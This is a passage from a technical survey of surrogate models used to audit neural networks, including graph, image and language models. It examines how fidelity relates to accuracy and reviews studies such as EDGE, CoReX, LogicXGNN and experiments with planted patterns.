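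*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network with an interpretable internal layer. The network matched all the opaque baselines on two datasets and performed slightly worse than two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forest, on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train.

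These results concern data in a single table, and "interpretable" is a broad term in them that includes even a neural network whose features people can name. A class expression of three to eight symbols is a much smaller model, so the concession about extremely small models applies to it more than the general claim that there is no trade-off. In Lehmann and Hitzler's cancer tests, the longer definitions predicted slightly better than the short ones. But greater length helps only if the extra conditions hold for new cases. On Mutagenesis, tDL's definitions could be as long as its tree required, but CELOE, which penalises length, predicted the held-out compounds better.

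## Surrogates trained on a network's predictions

A surrogate learns from the network's predictions instead of the true labels, so an auditor can fit one without true labels. The auditor needs only cases that the network can process and a knowledge base that describes them.

### The procedure

1. Collect a set of cases. Each one needs two descriptions, one in the form the network takes as input and one in the knowledge base.
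2. Run the network on the cases. Those it answers "yes" to become E⁺, and the others become E⁻.
3. Run a concept learner on E⁺ and E⁻ to get an expression.
4. Run the network on cases that the learner has not seen, and count how often the expression gives the same answer.

The two descriptions can differ a great deal. An image network receives pixels, while the knowledge base might record that a picture contains a cube. If the network responds to something the vocabulary has no name for, such as a background texture, the learner will either find no good expression or pick a named feature that tends to occur with the texture.

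### How fidelity limits accuracy

Let N be the network's accuracy, A the rule's accuracy and F the rule's fidelity, all on the same cases. Only the cases where the rule and the network differ can open a gap between A and N, so

|A − N| ≤ 1 − F.

If a network is 95% accurate and a rule has 95% fidelity to it, the rule's accuracy lies between 90% and 100%. The rule may still reproduce none of the network's errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the network gets 50 wrong and the rule differs from it on 50, and these may be the same 50 cases.

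| The rule differs from the network on | Fidelity | Rule's accuracy | Network errors that the rule repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 errors | 95% | 100% | 0 of 50 |
| 25 errors and 25 correct answers | 95% | 95% | 25 of 50 |
| 50 correct answers | 95% | 90% | 50 of 50 |

The rule in the first row is the true definition of the category. Somebody could have learned it from the labels without running the network, and it would still have 95% fidelity. So high fidelity to an accurate network is weak evidence that a rule reflects anything specific to that network.

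With yes-or-no answers, subtracting A from F gives a more useful figure. On cases where the network is right, matching the network and giving the true label are the same thing, so these cases add equally to F and A. On cases where the network is wrong, the rule either repeats the error, which adds to F, or corrects it, which adds to A. So

F − A = (share of cases where the rule repeats an error) − (share where it corrects one).

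In the ten-molecule example, F − A is 90% − 70% = 20 points for the chlorine rule, because it repeats both of the network's errors. For the nitro rule it is 60% − 80% = −20 points, because that rule corrects both. A rule that tossed a coin whenever the network was wrong would have an average F − A of zero.

### Concept learners as descriptions of graph networks

Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, tested CELOE and EvoLearner as surrogates for a relational graph convolutional network, a GNN that handles several types of relation. They used three datasets:

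- AIFB describes a research institute, and the task is to recognise members of its largest group.
- MUTAG describes molecules, and the task is to recognise mutagenic ones.
- BGS describes rock units in Great Britain, and the task is to tell two major types apart, those laid down by rivers and those laid down by glaciers.

They compared the two learners with two subgraph explainers, which explain an answer by selecting the part of the graph that matters most to it. PGExplainer trains another network to select that part. SubgraphX searches for the part that most supports the original network's answer.

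The table gives each explainer's accuracy against the true labels and its fidelity to the network, averaged over five runs. The scores for always answering "no" on AIFB and BGS and "yes" on MUTAG follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| | AIFB, truth | AIFB, network | MUTAG, truth | MUTAG, network | BGS, truth | BGS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELOE | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.503 | 0.490 |
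| EvoLearner | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| PGExplainer | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| SubgraphX | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.655 | 0.697 |
| Constant answer | about 0.58 | about 0.57 | about 0.66 | about 0.66 | about 0.66 | about 0.65 |
| Network, on validation data | 0.94 | | 0.72 | | 0.93 | |

The learned expressions are poor descriptions of the network. On BGS, both have lower fidelity than always predicting "no". On MUTAG, they are at most a few points better than always predicting "yes". AIFB is the only dataset on which either of them clearly beats a constant prediction.

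Both learners have high recall, above 0.9 in most tests. Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the richer language, in which "or" and counting let one expression cover many cases. A simpler explanation is that the expressions classify too many cases as positive. EvoLearner's expressions for BGS classify about three quarters of the rock units as positive, although only about a third are. CELOE's expressions for MUTAG classify about 91% of the molecules as mutagenic.

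The subgraph explainers have higher fidelity on all three datasets, but they have an advantage. A subgraph does not classify anything, so EDGE presumably scores it by running the network on the subgraph alone, which leaves the classifying to the network. A high score shows that the subgraph contains most of what the network needs, but the subgraph does not let anyone predict the network's answer to a new case without running the network. A class expression does, and there is only one for each class instead of one subgraph for each case.

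The lead also depends on the network. When Sapkota and colleagues switched to a network that uses attention, PGExplainer's accuracy on AIFB fell from 0.861 to 0.667 and SubgraphX's from 0.800 to 0.656. The learners were much faster. They took about a minute on AIFB and MUTAG and six minutes on BGS, while PGExplainer took two hours on MUTAG and twelve on BGS.

### Why the network's own accuracy is not a fair comparison

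The scores of 0.93 and 0.538 in the BGS columns were measured on different data, so they don't support a direct comparison between the network and the explainers. The network's 0.93 comes from validation data, which Sapkota and colleagues also used to decide when to stop training, and such figures tend to be too high. The explainers' figures come from a separate test set.

The bound from fidelity gives a rough estimate of the network's missing test accuracy. On AIFB, PGExplainer's scores imply a value between 0.761 and 0.961, which is compatible with 0.94. On BGS, the same calculation gives 0.379 to 0.973, too wide a range to help.

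The test sets are also very small. The reported averages are consistent with the standard test sets, which have 36 people, 68 molecules and 29 rock units, so one rock unit changes a BGS score by more than three points. A rule that matched the network on all 29 rock units could still, at 95% confidence, disagree with it on almost 10% of the population.

The network and the logical learners use slightly different information. Subgraph methods often treat a number in the data as just another node, while the logical learners have special support for numbers. This difference may partly explain low fidelity.

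### Closer to the truth than to the network

On MUTAG, EvoLearner's expressions match the true labels (0.718) slightly better than they match the network that supplied their examples (0.694). Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the dataset, a common benchmark for logical learners. The difference is small (8 of 340 answers over the five runs), and CELOE's expressions match the labels and the network equally well.

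The choice of examples may also have contributed. The learners received the network's answers on its whole training set, and the network had learned from most of those examples. Networks usually fit their training data better than new data. If this one did, most of its answers matched the true labels, and the learners had few of the network's errors to learn from. An auditor can avoid this by collecting the network's answers on cases it did not train on, which takes little work because those cases need no labels.

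F − A is negative for EvoLearner because its expressions correct more of the network's errors than they repeat. If the network is 72% accurate on the test molecules, as it was on the validation data, it makes about 95 errors in 340 answers. The expressions repeat roughly 44 of these and correct the rest, so when the network is wrong, they match its answer no more often than chance. SubgraphX, with F − A = 0.165, repeats many more errors than it corrects.

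For the two learners on AIFB and BGS, F − A is also close to zero, between −0.013 and 0.017. These values are hard to interpret because an accurate network makes very few errors on such small test sets.

### A warning sign for wrong answers

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) proposes a sign that auditors could use to spot a likely wrong answer without knowing the true label. The paper's graph network classifies molecules as mutagenic or not. GNNExplainer, another subgraph explainer, marks the atoms and bonds that most influenced each answer. DL-Learner then learns expressions from 530 molecules, using the network's answers as labels. It learns some expressions from the whole molecules and others from only the marked parts.

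The result is a pool of 26 short expressions, such as ∃hasStructure.Nitrogen_dioxide. Most are weak surrogates. Those learned from whole molecules agree with the network on 56% to 59% of cases on average, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Those learned from the marked parts average 77% for mutagenic molecules and 56% for the others. One expression, ∃hasAtom.Carbon, is true of every molecule, so it can't separate mutagenic molecules from the others.

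Himmelhuber and colleagues use the pool to explain single answers. For each molecule, they find the expressions that apply to it and ask a reasoner for a justification, a minimal set of statements that proves that the expression applies. They then calculate what they call fidelity:

(atoms and bonds in the justification that GNNExplainer marked) / (all atoms and bonds in the justification).

Suppose an expression applies to a molecule because it has a methyl group, a carbon atom bonded to three hydrogen atoms. If GNNExplainer marked two of those three bonds, the score is 2/3. The score measures the overlap between two explanations, not fidelity in the usual sense.

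On 800 test molecules, the overlap was much lower when the network was wrong:

| Network's answer | Correct answers | Average overlap | Wrong answers | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 371 | 0.96 | 29 | 0.66 |
| Not mutagenic | 374 | 0.82 | 26 | 0.44 |

An auditor could use this difference to decide which answers to check first. Only 55 of the 800 answers are wrong, so about 7% of random checks would find an error. Suppose a cut-off flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 44 wrong answers and about 75 correct ones, so 37% of checks on flagged answers would find an error. These two rates are invented because the paper gives only averages, and the real rates depend on how much the scores vary from molecule to molecule. Himmelhuber and colleagues note that the difference may not be enough to identify a wrong answer clearly.

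The score also relies on GNNExplainer. Himmelhuber and colleagues assume that the tool represents the network's decisions well, but they do not test this. A low overlap might mean that the network used unusual evidence or that GNNExplainer marked the wrong atoms. The network is 93% accurate on these 800 molecules, but the paper elsewhere gives its accuracy as 85%. The test set may therefore include molecules that the network trained on, and its errors on new molecules may be different.

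### Clauses about images

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, present CoReX, a surrogate for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. CoReX solves the problem of vocabulary by taking its terms from the network. The last convolutional layer has hundreds of filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. CoReX traces an answer back through the network to find how much each filter contributed and which pixels were involved. It keeps the filters that contributed most, treats each as a concept, and works out where their regions lie relative to each other. Aleph, the ILP system, receives these facts with the network's answers as labels.

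For a network that tells teapots from vases, one possible clause is

`is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).`

Image A shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both count in favour of the answer. This rule covers only teapots that face right, so Aleph has to add other clauses for the rest. CoReX identifies each filter only by number, so a person has to name the spout filter by looking at the image regions where it contributes most and deciding that it responds to spouts.

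Finzel and colleagues report fidelity between 0.986 and 1.000, far above anything in EDGE, but they describe no held-out images for the clauses. Their "training" and "test" results differ in whether the image network was trained on the images, and in both cases they appear to score the clauses on the images Aleph learned from. Aleph can score highly on those images without finding general rules, because it stores any example that no clause covers as a separate fact.

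The clauses can reproduce the network's errors. On one set of 400 new photographs of women and men, the network was wrong on 57 and the clauses differed from it on only one, so they repeated at least 56 errors. Another experiment used faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their natural places or swapped around. On 500 such images from its training data, the network made 7 errors and the clauses differed from it on 7 images. Finzel and colleagues do not report whether these are the same 7. If they are, the clauses classify all 500 images correctly and so reproduce none of the network's errors, despite a fidelity of 98.6%.

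Finzel and colleagues also intervened in the network, which is a stronger test than counting agreements. They first switched off the filters that CoReX had discarded as irrelevant. Then they also switched off the filters that appear in the clauses and measured how much the network's F1 dropped.

| Images | F1 without the discarded filters | F1 without the clauses' filters as well |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and swapped faces, seen in training | 0.992 | 0.299 |
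| Natural and swapped faces, new | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, seen in training | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women and men, new | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, seen in training | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, new | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly relies on the filters that the clauses mention to classify the faces, but it classifies the teapots and the tissue equally well without the filters in their clauses. Those clauses may still describe a pattern that correlates with the network's answers, but other filters can replace the ones they mention. Part of the difference may come from the number of filters removed, since the clauses for the faces use 44 filters and those for the teapots only 10. It would have helped to also test the network with an equal number of other filters switched off, chosen from those that CoReX rates as relevant but no clause mentions.

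One clause for recognising women depended on an artefact at the border of the image. Finzel and colleagues excluded that concept and ran Aleph again. The new clauses covered all the earlier examples except the one with the artefact. This illustrates the Rashomon effect among surrogates, where different sets of rules fit a network's predictions about equally well. Excluding the concept changed only the description of the network, not how the network classified images.

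### Queries that expose a shortcut

Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues use database queries as surrogates in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*. A query lists conditions joined by "and", such as "the image contains a large cube and a large cylinder". Their experiment has only one role, "contains", so such queries can also be written as EL expressions.

Their method starts from the most specific query for each image that the network assigns to a class, which lists every object in the image with all its properties. It then repeatedly merges the two most similar queries. To merge two, it pairs each object in one with each object in the other and keeps the properties they share. Take two images:

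- The first contains a large gray metal cube and a large red rubber cylinder.
- The second contains a large gray rubber cube and a large blue metal cylinder.

Pairing the cubes gives "a large gray cube", and pairing the cylinders gives "a large cylinder". The mixed pairs give "a large metal object" and "a large rubber object". The merged query requires all four conditions. The method then deletes redundant conditions and discards queries that are too long.

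Liartis and colleagues look especially for queries with a precision or recall of 1. A query with a precision of 1 returns only images that the network assigns to the class, so it is a sufficient condition for that classification. A query with a recall of 1 returns all of those images, so it is a necessary condition. Both conditions hold only for the images in the dataset, so they do not establish soundness or completeness.

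The dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, consists of computer-generated images of simple objects and deliberately includes a misleading pattern. Images in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always gray in the training and validation images, but it can have other colours in the test images. Liartis and colleagues report that the network reached 99.4% accuracy on the validation images. On the test images, it recognised only 118 of the 750 in class 1.

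The best query for class 1 with perfect precision was "a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object". It returned 83 of the 125 images that the network assigned to the class. Liartis and colleagues then removed one condition at a time:

| Query | Images the network assigns to class 1 | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| Large gray cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |
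| Large cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |

The metal object makes little difference, but without the gray colour, precision drops from 100% to 16%. Gray is still not strictly necessary, because the network also assigned 25 images to class 1 that match the last query but not the first.

The query for class 3 shows how a surrogate can help find a network's individual errors. The query was "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which is the true rule for the class. It returned 750 images, and the network assigned 748 of them to class 3. The other two both contained a large gray cube.

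Two conditions made this audit easier. The dataset came with a record of every object's colour, size, shape and material, which real photographs lack. More importantly, the large cubes in class 1 were always gray in the validation images but not always gray in the test images. Adding "gray" to the true rule would not have excluded any validation image in the class, so an auditor who had queried the network only on images like those would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut.

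### Scoring the explanation that people see

Some surrogates translate their rules before showing them to users, and the translation can be inaccurate. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, two rule learners for graph networks, turn parts of graphs into abstract concepts, learn a formula over those concepts, and then show the user an example subgraph for each concept. Their published fidelity scores are for the formula. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *LogicXGNN* that the user sees only the subgraphs, which may not match the formula.

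GraphTrail can produce molecules with a hydrogen atom in a ring, which is chemically impossible. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, it reaches 66% fidelity with its abstract concepts. Geng and colleagues write in their introduction that none of its subgraphs for that dataset is chemically valid, but they later report that 62% are. On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules can enter the brain, they report that 0% are valid.

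They propose a measure called data-grounded fidelity, which applies the final rules to real test graphs:

Fid_D = Σ w(y) · [the rules give y] / Σ w(y).

The sums run over the test graphs, y is the network's answer for a graph, and the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w(y) stop the more common answer from dominating the score. Suppose the network answers "yes" to 90 graphs and "no" to 10. A rule that always answers "yes" has an ordinary fidelity of 90%, but only 50% if both answers have the same total weight. If a method has separate rules for "yes" and "no" and both or neither apply to a graph, that graph counts as a failure, so scores can drop well below 50%.

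LogicXGNN, their own method, builds its rules as follows.

1. It records the shape of the graph around each node, up to the distance from which the network can collect information.
2. A decision tree finds a few numbers in the network's last layer that separate its answers well, with a threshold for each. Every node thus gets a pattern of ones and zeros.
3. Shape and pattern together form a predicate, which is true of a graph if it is true of at least one node.
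4. A second decision tree predicts the network's answer from the predicates, and its paths become the rules.
5. Further trees translate the patterns of ones and zeros into input features, such as the type of atom at the centre.

In a small example in the paper, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
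|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | no rules | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 39.0% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 9.6% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB (who acted with whom) | 0.0% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

GraphTrail scored exactly 50% on BBBP in all three runs, the same score as always predicting one class. GLGExplainer does badly partly because its rules conflict. On Mutagenicity, one subgraph it links to one class is part of a larger subgraph it links to the other, so both rules can apply to the same molecule. LogicXGNN's rules cannot conflict in this way because each graph follows only one path through a decision tree. LogicXGNN was also the only one of the three to finish within 12 hours on three much larger social-network datasets, where it scored 87%, 65% and 60%.

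These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, since Geng and colleagues tried several tree depths and reported the best result. A bigger problem for an audit is that LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classified correctly. This leaves out the network's errors, which an auditor most wants to find. A rule could score above 80% by describing only the network's correct classifications.

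Geng and colleagues suggest that their method extends to classifying single nodes, but they did not develop or test this extension, according to *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026). Cavalcante and Rocha study a simplified graph network whose score for each class is a weighted sum of the features of nearby nodes, so one can calculate exactly which features are enough to determine the network's answer.

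Suppose four words in a document and its neighbours contribute +4, +3, +1 and −2 to the lead of the predicted class over its only rival. The method tries dropping each word in turn. It keeps a word only if dropping it would make the lead negative in the worst case, in which all dropped words with positive contributions disappear and those with negative contributions stay.

- Dropping the +4 word leaves 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so it can go.
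- Dropping the +3 word as well would leave 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays.
- Dropping the +1 word leaves 3 − 2 = 1, so it can go.
- The −2 word already counts in the worst case, so it can go too.

So the +3 word alone is enough to guarantee the answer. If the method had started with the +3 word, it would have kept the +4 word instead. Both explanations are correct, and which one the auditor sees depends on the order of the steps.

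Cavalcante and Rocha then train decision trees on conditions such as "this word appears in the node's explanation, at a distance of one step". They report fidelity up to 30.2% higher than LogicXGNN's, with up to 83.8% fewer rules. But calculating the explanation requires the network's answer, so the trees' inputs already depend on the answer they have to predict, which makes high fidelity easier to reach. Nobody can use these rules to predict how the network will classify a new node without running the network first.

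## Experiments where the right explanation is known

On real data, researchers have no independent record of what a network learned, so they can check a surrogate only against the network's answers. Some have therefore built datasets around a pattern they chose, trained a network on each, and checked whether the explanation contains the pattern.

### A graph with planted houses

Köhler and Heindorf built a graph of 15,000 nodes. Two thirds of them form a random network, in which each new node links to three existing ones. The rest form 1,000 "houses" of five nodes, each attached to the random part by one edge. A house has a roof node of type A, two middle nodes of type B linked to the roof and to each other, and two floor nodes of type C, each linked to the other and to the middle node above it. In the random part, types A, B and C each make up 20% of the nodes and type D makes up 40%.

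The task is to tell whether a B node belongs to a house, which is true of half of them. A GNN with two layers reached an accuracy of 97%. Köhler and Heindorf then searched for EL expressions that explain its "yes" answers:

1. Start with 10,000 random expressions of the form B ⊓ ∃to.X, where "to" is the only role and X is one of the four types.
2. Copy each expression and add another ∃to.X to the copy at a random place.
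3. Score all 20,000 expressions and keep the best 10,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.

They ran this search with two scores. The first was fidelity to the network on a separate graph. For the second, which used no data, the program built 100 small graphs that satisfy each expression, ran the network on them and combined the network's raw outputs for "in a house". It then subtracted 0.5 for every class name in the expression, to discourage long expressions.

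The table gives the range for three expressions of each kind. The last group contains definitions of the house that Köhler and Heindorf wrote themselves.

| Expressions | Fidelity | Match with the house | Highest network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for network output | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 11.89 to 12.52 |
| Chosen for fidelity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 to 2.67 |
| Written by hand | 0.93 to 0.96 | 1.00 | −1.91 to 2.35 |

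The match score is the number of house nodes that the expression covers, divided by the sum of five and the number of class names in the expression that fit nowhere in the house. B ⊓ ∃to.A covers two of the five nodes and both of its class names fit, so it scores 2/5 = 0.4.

The top expression chosen for fidelity was

B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.C ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B)).

It describes a B node with an A neighbour and a C neighbour, where the C neighbour is linked to a C and to a B that has a B neighbour. These are the roof, the floor and the two middle nodes of a house. The expressions chosen for output, by contrast, are useless for predicting the network's answers on this data. Their fidelity is about 0.50, and a rule that always gave the same answer would do as well because half of the B nodes are in houses.

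### What the faithful rule leaves out

The graph with the highest output, 12.52, does not contain a house. Köhler and Heindorf deleted one kind of edge at a time from it to see how the output changed. Deleting the edges between B and D nodes lowered the output to 5.87, a larger drop than for any kind of edge that occurs in a house, even though houses contain no D nodes. Deleting A–B edges lowered it to 7.75, B–B edges to 8.08 and B–C edges to 9.91.

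They conclude that the network learned spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the label in the training data but aren't part of its definition. The training data make this doubtful for the D nodes. A B node in the random part has about six neighbours on average, two or three of them of type D, whereas a B node in a house has at most one D neighbour, at the other end of the edge that attaches the house. D neighbours are therefore evidence against a house in the training data. A more likely explanation is that the training data contained no such combinations of neighbours, so training did little to limit the network's output on them. Deleting the B–D edges also cuts off the nodes connected through the D nodes, so the drop may not be due to the D nodes alone.

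The faithful rule fails on this graph. It requires a C neighbour that has a C neighbour of its own, and the node almost certainly has none, since deleting the C–C edges left the output at exactly 12.52. Yet this output is far above anything the network produced for the house definitions, so the rule is very probably incomplete in the strict sense, despite its fidelity of 0.97. The network may well also reject some small graphs that satisfy a correct definition of the house, since its output never rose above −1.91 on graphs built from the shortest handwritten definition.

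The limits of EL may partly explain the low fidelity of the other expressions. Some of them repeat conditions such as ∃to.B. The repetition doesn't change the meaning, since one B neighbour satisfies both copies, but the program that builds the graphs can give each copy its own neighbour. The search may therefore have found that the network responds to several B neighbours, a condition that EL cannot express but ALCQ can, as ≥2 to.B.

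Because the house defines the category, a search for fidelity would probably arrive at it for any accurate network, however that network worked. So the perfect match with the house, which Köhler and Heindorf take as a sign that the expressions explain the network correctly, is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested what input a GNN needs, using an earlier version of the dataset. For the middle nodes, the triangle at the top of the house or the square at the bottom usually led to the correct answer, as the whole house did. For the roof node, the entropy of the network's answer, a measure of its uncertainty, was 1.21 with the whole house as input and 1.25 with only the node itself. Although the house was the right definition, it was often not the smallest sufficient evidence for this network.

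Fidelity and network output rank the expressions in opposite orders, so someone has to choose which one an explanation should maximise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves a similar result for three measures of faithfulness, any two of which can rank the same explanations differently. Köhler and Heindorf prefer fidelity because it takes every node into account, and they regard the high-output graphs as outliers. In an audit, searching for high fidelity yields a rule that predicts the network's usual answers, while searching for high output finds cases where that rule fails.

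### Whether familiar data is enough

An auditor may reply that no such graph will ever reach the network, so the network's output on it is irrelevant. Several researchers take this view. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects to explanations that combine features from different cases, because the combinations break regularities that all real cases obey. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) searches for graphs with a high network output, as Köhler and Heindorf did, but also favors graphs that the network represents much like the average training graph of the class. Without this second criterion, the graph for mutagenic molecules scored even higher but no longer contained the nitrogen dioxide group, the feature known to matter.

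Das and Heindorf (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, generate candidate graphs with a model trained on the same data as the network. In one comparison, on a film dataset, the network assigned graphs from a simpler generator an average class probability of 0.999, but those graphs contained only 36% of the groups of nodes that characterise each class in the data. Graphs from their own generator received 0.955 and contained 89% of these groups.

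The reply is sound as long as new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It does not establish how much a new case can differ from the old ones before the rule fails, and the experiments suggest that a small difference can be enough.

*GNNInterpreter* provides one such test. Its network sorts graphs by which of several small shapes they contain, with an accuracy of 99.64%. One of the shapes is called House-X. The graph that the search generated for this class did not match House-X, but it suggested that the network was only checking how many differently coloured neighbours certain nodes had. Eight other shapes pass the same check. The researchers attached each of them to 5,000 graphs, none of which should count as House-X:

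| Shape attached | Classified as House-X, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| House-X itself | 4,990 |
| The look-alike that misled the network least | 2,749 |
| The look-alike that misled the network most | 4,403 |

The rule "contains House-X" describes the network almost perfectly on the original test graphs, but its fidelity is only between 12% and 45% on the look-alikes. These graphs are ordinary apart from one small shape, and an auditor who looked only at familiar data would have had no reason to test the rule on them.

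In that case a better rule existed and someone could have found it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a case in which familiar data cannot settle the matter. They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to label strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
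- Nesting: in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind, so both rules were at least 99% faithful to all 270 networks. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, so the two rules always disagree on them. Some networks almost always followed one rule and some the other. Which rule a network followed depended on the number of layers, the training settings and sometimes only the random seed.

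A third group of networks followed neither rule and answered "yes" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. On the familiar strings, that rule is right for every positive but only half of the negatives, which makes it 75% accurate, and the networks clearly did not use it there. No auditor would have picked it as a surrogate. The common remedy of listing all the rules that fit the familiar data and preparing for each would also miss this rule, because it does not fit that data.

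Class expressions cannot state either counting rule for strings of every length, but the problem would arise in any language, because two rules that agree on all the data have the same fidelity. Looking inside the networks did help tell the rules apart. Li and colleagues found that networks whose attention (the weights that determine which parts of the input to draw on) tracked misplaced brackets in familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But switching off some of the attention components that tracked these brackets made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so the components indicated the rule without implementing it.

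Fidelity often drops on new data, but not always. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified part of a transformer's attention and compared the result with the original. On a bracket task, a version that kept only four dimensions nearly matched the original's predictions for familiar bracket structures but deviated considerably for new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Simplified versions of a network trained on Java code were less faithful on other programming languages, but their fidelity did not visibly drop on Java code with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this is because nearby text in real code gives enough other clues about which bracket comes next.

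*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should test explanations on data where the supposed mechanism still works and the competing shortcuts do not, as Li and colleagues did. An auditor can at least keep measuring fidelity on each month's new cases, if the knowledge base describes them.

### Tracking a network without its advantage

EL comes close to expressing what makes a house, so the faithful rule could be nearly as accurate as the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies surrogates whose language is too weak for that. The surrogates are linear models, which predict a number by adding up weighted features, and the score is

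R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the values to predict).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On data about medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh compared three models:

| Model | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate has an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, so it follows the network closely. It still predicts costs worse than a linear model unrelated to the network.

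A linear surrogate cannot reproduce whatever raises the network's R² above 0.78, because no linear model can beat the one that best fits the true costs on a given population. The further drop to 0.67 is more surprising, and perhaps not typical. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same people, that drop would mean that adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A linear correction rarely improves a network that much, so some of the drop probably comes from the fitting or the choice of test cases.

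The ceiling applies to logical rules too. If no expression of up to five symbols is more than 75% accurate on some population, then no surrogate of that length is either, even for a network that is 95% accurate. But the loss of accuracy would be easier to notice, because a rule's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can fall below the network's. The insurance surrogate lost 20 points of R² at a reported fidelity of 0.92, whereas a yes-or-no rule with 92% fidelity can be at most eight points less accurate than the network. That gap can still be larger than the network's advantage over a rule learned from the labels.

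The size of the loss depends on the surrogate's language. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds predictors from explanations that give each feature its own curve instead of a single weight. These predictors lost little compared with the opaque model, which had an AUC of 0.917, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A readable model of the same form, fitted directly to the labels, had an AUC of 0.900. However, a richer language makes surrogates longer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 medical models and wrote surrogates for them. Its surrogates were more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of the 32, but had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's.

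Eshbaugh also tested how surrogates behave on unfamiliar data, using a network that predicts California house prices. The network was trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. Its "typical error" here means its root mean squared error.

| Districts | Surrogate's R² against the network | Surrogate's error minus the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
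| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

An auditor who kept measuring fidelity would notice the change in the poorest districts. In the richest districts, fidelity stayed the same even though the network had become less accurate than its surrogate, and the auditor would need the true prices to detect this. The same can happen with a logical rule, because fidelity only compares two sets of predictions with each other. It can stay the same while both become less accurate, even if one loses less accuracy than the other.

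### The same answers for different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examine when one language model can stand in for another. Auditors can inspect the inside of open models, but many widely used models are closed, so it would be convenient to draw conclusions about closed models by studying open ones. The study covers eleven models from four families. On the main benchmark, each model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

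Chlenski and colleagues measured two kinds of agreement between models:

- Prediction fidelity compares the models' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes".
- Attribution fidelity compares what happens when the researchers delete one sentence at a time. The change in a model's log-odds shows how much it relied on that sentence.

Agreement in predictions and in attributions is measured as a squared correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for attributions fell to 0.168. Across seven test settings, agreement was higher for predictions than for attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

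Much of this gap arises because the models are mostly right. Two accurate models lean towards "yes" on the same questions and "no" on the others, so their predictions correlate highly even if the models have nothing else in common. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, and among the others they were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much more than predictions did (0.559 and 0.214 for "yes" questions). The study therefore shows that agreement on answers cannot replace a test of reasons, but not that reasons are always harder to match than answers. A rule's fidelity to an accurate network is inflated in the same way.

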